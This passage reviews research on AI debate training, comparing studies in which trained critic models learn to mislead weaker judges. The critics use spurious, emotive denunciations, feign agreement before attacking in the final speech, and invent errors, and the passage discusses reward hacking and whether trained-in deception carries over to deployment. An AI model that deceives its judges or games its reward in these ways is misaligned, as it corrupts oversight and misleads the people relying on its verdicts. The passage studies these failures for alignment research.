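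Sharing weights may also matter, because when the same model trains as proposer and critic, practice at finding errors may improve its own solutions. A frozen critic removes that practice. The learning rate could be another factor. Training with a frozen critic involves only one learner, so it may not have needed the lower rate used in the other debates. If the frozen-critic runs kept the baseline's rate, they would also have begun exploiting the judge sooner. Kenton and colleagues describe these runs as preliminary and report neither their learning rate nor their accuracy curves, so these explanations are unconfirmed.

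A further experiment could separate some of them. In the main runs, the critic seemed to stop improving about 25% of the way through training. Researchers could freeze the critic at that point and keep training only the proposer. If the proposer's accuracy held, the critic would need training to become good but would not need to keep adapting afterward. If accuracy fell as the proposer learned the frozen critic's blind spots, the critic would need to keep learning as long as the proposer does.

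## Training runs in which the critic learned to mislead the judge

A critic that keeps learning can also learn to mislead the judge. Word limits mostly contained this in the Google DeepMind runs. Wells and colleagues (2026) trained a critic that was allowed to write much more, and it led the judge to reject more and more correct answers. Kenton and colleagues describe this work as concurrent with theirs. The first signs that trained debaters learn to mislead judges date from 2023.

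### Early training on reading questions

The earliest training experiments used the reading task described above, in which debaters defend assigned answers about a story that the judge can't see. Radhakrishnan reported one of them in a 2023 research update from Anthropic. Two copies of Claude 2 each wrote a single argument without seeing the other's, because earlier models had failed to engage with their opponents. If the judge gave a debater's answer probability $p$, the debater's reward was

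$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A judge who was 80% sure of one answer therefore paid its defender about 1.39 and the opponent −1.39.

While the judge stayed unchanged, the debater learned a stock opening for defending wrong answers. It granted that the other answer might look right at first glance, then claimed that a closer look favored its own. Radhakrishnan fixed this by training the judge on the correct answers alongside the debater. Over 50 steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge trained without seeing any arguments stayed at about 67%. Stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate.

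This remedy needs correct answers, which developers won't have for the tasks where they most want to use debate. Radhakrishnan suggested training the judge on tasks with known answers, then freezing it and training debaters on a new kind of task. That would test whether the judge's resistance to tricks carries over to the new task, but the update reports no such experiment.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael kept the judge fixed while they trained the debaters. The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and gave two speeches each. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, initially agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although consultants argue for the right answer only half the time. The researchers therefore trained it to imitate human verdicts from earlier debates before they trained the debaters.

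They trained the debaters with a form of direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of outputs instead of scoring one output at a time. At each turn, the debater wrote two speeches for the same side. The debate continued from both, and each speech's reward $r$ was the judge's average confidence in that side at the end. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the model before this training and $\pi$ the model during it. Then

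$$h=\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}$$

measures how far training has come to favor speech $y_1$ over speech $y_2$. Ordinary DPO knows only which speech was better, so it treats a narrow win like a decisive one. Arnesen and colleagues used the size of the win too, by moving $\sigma(\beta h)$ toward

$$\sigma\big(\gamma\,(r_1-r_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

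For debate they set $\gamma=7$ and $\beta=0.5$. If two speeches leave the judge 70% and 50% confident, the target is $\sigma(1.4)$, or about 80%. To match it, $h$ has to reach 2.8, which makes the better speech about 16 times likelier than before relative to the worse one. (A small extra term also raises the better speech's probability directly.)

The starting model won 31% of debates against other versions of itself, and the fully trained model won 67%. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points over the same training. Consultants trained the same way became more convincing without making the judge more accurate. Averaged over all stages of training, judge accuracy depended on how much of the argument for each answer the judge saw together.

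| Protocol | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | Speeches for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Speeches for each answer, scored separately and averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Speeches for both answers together | 75% |
| Debate | Speeches for both answers, by debaters who see each other's openings | 77% |

Only the last two points involve debaters trained against each other, and refutation may not explain even those. Verdicts were equally accurate when each side gave a single speech and neither could respond to the other. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* similarly reports that most of the benefit from untrained critics came from their opening stance.

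Training with an opponent, however, seemed to limit judge exploitation. The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than it had at the start, while the consultant, which had no opponent, quoted 70% fewer, though that drop was barely significant. Arnesen and colleagues also used an untrained GPT-4o to judge the same models. Its judgments of which debaters were more persuasive correlated almost perfectly with the trained judge's (0.98). For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they were learning what worked on one particular judge.

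The optimization was modest. The judge accepted 36% of the consultant's claims at first and about 50% after training. Half of the claims were true, so a perfect judge would also have accepted 50%, and training had not yet made the judge accept too many. The judge was also a stronger model than the debaters, and its only disadvantage was that it couldn't read the story. A preliminary experiment by the NYU Alignment Research Group, with one speech per side, had found that judge accuracy rose with skill in both debate and the consultancy baselines, so the contrast between them may depend on the setup.

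The experiment also could not test whether training produces better answers, because the debaters argued assigned sides. Michael acknowledged this in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, saying the research had made the supervisor more accurate but not yet the trained model.

### A critic with the last word

Wells and colleagues let the proposer choose its own answer. Both debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model, and the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. In a parallel set of runs, the same Qwen model was also the judge. The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a standard set of competition problems with known answers.

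They compared four kinds of training:

- a single-player baseline, which they call consultancy, although the proposer picks its answer
- a two-turn debate with a solution and a critique
- a four-turn debate that adds a rebuttal by the proposer and a closing speech by the critic
- training on a verifiable reward

With the Llama judge, both debates led to higher proposer accuracy on new problems than the baseline but lower accuracy than the verifiable reward, as the researchers had hoped. With the Qwen judge, all four accuracy curves rose together. That judge could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly, so a critic had little to add.

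After about 50 steps of the four-turn run with the Llama judge, the share of correct verdicts dropped sharply, mostly because the judge was rejecting right answers. The proposer's accuracy kept rising, which can happen when right answers still earn more reward than wrong ones. False rejections also increased with the Qwen judge, but more slowly and less severely. This is worrying because the Qwen judge needed no help to begin with, so the critic could do little except mislead it.

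Wells and colleagues read the debates and found that the critic had learned two strategies. In the first, which they call a spurious-critique strategy, the critic condemned every solution in harsh, emotive language, repeating that it was incomplete or inadequate without naming a real flaw. In the second, which appeared in the four-turn debates, the critic first agreed that the solution looked correct, then denounced it in the closing speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. The stock opening in the Anthropic experiment similarly conceded a little before attacking.

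Some of the harsh critiques may have been justified under the rules. The judge had to decide whether the proposal was valid, and a solution can reach the right number while skipping steps that a full proof would need. Rejecting such a solution counts as an error under the answer key. Kenton and colleagues ruled out this kind of critique by telling their judge to consider only the final answer.

These results are preliminary. The published curves come from a single random seed, although Wells and colleagues say their other experiments were consistent with them. They also spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the baseline's, and did not test each part of the debate separately, so better prompts could explain part of the debates' lead over the baseline. A 100-step run cost only about $250, so repeating the runs would be inexpensive.

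### Repairs proposed and repairs tested

Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the debate more than the particular models. The critic always gains by getting the solution rejected, gets no reward for honesty, and speaks last. They expect the effects of prompts and starting weights, by contrast, to fade with enough training. The Google DeepMind runs support this expectation for prompts, since a critic told to be an honest broker became as adversarial as one told to attack.

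They suggest penalizing the critic heavily whenever the proposer can identify a critique as spurious, and having both sides submit closing statements simultaneously. They don't know whether such patches would produce a robust protocol or only a series of subtler failures. Neither they nor Kenton and colleagues report training with either change.

The penalty for spurious critiques would need careful tuning. Suppose that the critic gets a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for conceding, and that a spurious critique of a right answer wins 60% of the time and is exposed by the proposer 20% of the time. The penalty must then be larger than 0.6/0.2, or 3, to make conceding the better choice. If the same procedure wrongly labels 10% of genuine critiques as spurious, a penalty of 3 lowers the average reward for a genuine critique by 0.3. If the same judge also decides which accusations to uphold, the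 proposer could exploit it by calling every critique spurious.

Simultaneous statements would remove the advantage of speaking last, but would not stop the critic from using a style the judge favors. The debaters in the Anthropic experiment wrote simultaneously, and their stock opening still worked until further training made the judge resistant to it.

Researchers have tried several related changes in training:

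| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Limit the critic's visible text | Prevented the collapse in accuracy at Google DeepMind, but the critic still used emphatic language |
| Give the proposer the last word | Helped a weakened judge, with no advantage for the normal judge in preliminary runs |
| Allow draws | No better than the single-player baseline in preliminary runs |
| Use a frozen critic | No better than the baseline in preliminary runs |
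| Reward the critic for bringing the judge to the true verdict | The critic learned slowly, and the reward required correct answers |
| Train the judge on correct answers | Removed the stock opening in the Anthropic experiment |

The results for draws are discouraging for anyone who hopes to spare the critic from objecting when it finds nothing wrong, although Kenton and colleagues give few details of those runs. Another option is to let the critic choose whether to agree, as in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, and reward it when the verdict matches its choice. An honest critic could then be rewarded when the answer was right. But whenever the critic agreed, the debaters would no longer be opponents, and both would be rewarded for a wrong answer that the judge was inclined to accept. That study trained no debaters, so it provides no evidence of how a rewarded critic would behave.

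When asked in his talk whether rewarding wins teaches debaters to lie, Michael replied that the other debater has to point out the lies. He added that judges could refuse to believe debaters who break agreed rules of good faith, and that the opponent could help enforce those rules. A critic that holds its attack until the closing speech avoids this kind of enforcement.

### Why the two mathematics studies read differently

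Kenton and colleagues present debate as a way to reduce reward hacking, but they say Wells and colleagues' results show reward hacking getting worse while accuracy rose. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain this contrast.

| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Room for improvement on the problems | Little, according to Kenton and colleagues | Substantial |
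| Private reasoning | Up to 768 tokens | No stated limit for the critic |
| Critic's visible text | Up to 768 tokens a turn | 50 to 150 words |
| Judge in the main comparison | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Last speaker | Critic | Critic, or proposer where there is a rebuttal |

Kenton and colleagues emphasize the difficulty of the problems. They say the Qwen model had largely mastered MATH before training, as proposer and probably as critic too. That would have left the critic few real flaws to find. In the Google DeepMind runs, the proposer at its best still got about a quarter of new problems wrong.

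They also think this ceiling is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. A proposer with less space makes more mistakes, which leaves room for improvement, but some of that improvement could be learning to fit solutions within the limit. The limit also affects the critic, which may not have enough space to check a difficult solution but can declare it inadequate with almost no reasoning.

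The limits on visible text differ in the other direction. At about three words to four tokens, 768 tokens is nearly 600 words, four times the longest critique that Kenton and colleagues allowed. When Kenton and colleagues set no limit, their critic won almost every debate. Wells and colleagues may have seen an intermediate case, in which the critic had enough room to overwhelm the judge but the proposer's accuracy didn't collapse.

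The judges matter too. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite could check a disputed step before ruling. When Kenton and colleagues weakened this judge, their critic also started bluffing, and the two studies look much more alike in those runs.

A difference in the training method may also have contributed, though neither team discusses it. Kenton and colleagues compared several critiques of the same solution, so a critique that exposed a real flaw could score higher than weaker ones. Wells and colleagues compared critics across eight separate debates on the same problem, each with its own solution, so a critic given a wrong solution could score above average whatever it wrote. This makes it harder for the critic to learn which critiques are good, and easier for a generic denunciation to be rewarded for reasons unrelated to its quality.

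Finally, the studies emphasize different measures. Both groups want the proposer to become more accurate, but Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in the judge's MCC, while Wells and colleagues treat proposer accuracy as the main sign of success and report the judge's errors as a separate problem. A hypothetical run in which 90% of the proposer's answers are right throughout shows how far these measures can diverge.

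| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 90% | 30% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40% | 2% |
| Judge accuracy | 87% | 37% |
| MCC | 0.42 | 0.19 |

The judge has become much worse by both of its measures, but the proposer still has good reason to be right. Early on, the judge was about twice as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one, and later it is 15 times as likely. However, the difference between the two acceptance rates has shrunk from 50 percentage points to 28, which makes the training signal harder to distinguish from noise. A run like this would count as reward hacking under Kenton and colleagues' definition, but could still be a success by the measure Wells and colleagues watch most closely.

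### Does it matter if the critic lies?

Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defense attorney and mostly don't mind if it lies, because deployment keeps only the proposer's first answer. Wells and colleagues see important flaws in the critic's incentives and in giving it the last word. But they accept that someone who cares only about the proposals might tolerate a dishonest critic, and their accuracy curves support that view. The two groups disagree about whether the critic's dishonesty does damage beyond its own turn.

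Deleting the critic's text at deployment does not remove what the model learned by writing it, because the same weights are used to serve users. If bluffs win debates, training will have repeatedly reinforced bluffing in the deployed model. The model might bluff only when given the critic's prompt, or it might also bluff in other contexts.

Kenton and colleagues worry that a coding model rewarded for tampering with tests could acquire a general tendency to act as if the ends justify the means, and preventing this is their primary motivation for debate. The same worry applies to a critic rewarded for inventing quotations, since it is also learning to deceive. They leave the effects of debate training on deception and scheming to future work. It is mildly reassuring that their proposer kept solving problems normally while a critic instructed to deceive invented errors. But those runs measured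 performance on mathematics, and a test of honesty on unrelated tasks would be more informative. Giving the critic weights separate from the proposer's would remove the concern but take more memory.

Training can also replace useful criticism with dishonest criticism. If a stock denunciation wins as often as a specific objection, the critic gets no extra reward for finding the specific objection. Training then no longer pushes the proposer to fix particular mistakes, which was the reason for having a critic. Word limits on the critic carry a similar risk.

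The critic's honesty matters more if developers want to use the critic after training. Kenton and colleagues suggest occasionally running the full debate at deployment to catch undesirable behavior. They also expect people to audit the results of debates and revise the rules. A critic that condemns every answer would do little to help detect problems, and an auditor reading its critiques would have to check each accusation from scratch.

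Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be substantially harder to detect on tasks without known answers. A judge can check a disputed calculation but has no similar test for a complaint that an essay lacks depth or that a research plan is inadequate. The critic in the Wells experiment learned to make complaints of this kind.

A developer who could see only the verdicts used as the reward could not tell whether the critic was doing harm, and so would not know which run to stop. The critic came to win more often both in the Wells experiment, where the proposer improved, and in Google DeepMind's runs without word limits, where the proposer's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues propose training smaller models on tasks of this kind and using a more powerful model's judgments in place of known answers. This would help distinguish the two cases, provided the stronger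 model isn't also misled by the critic.
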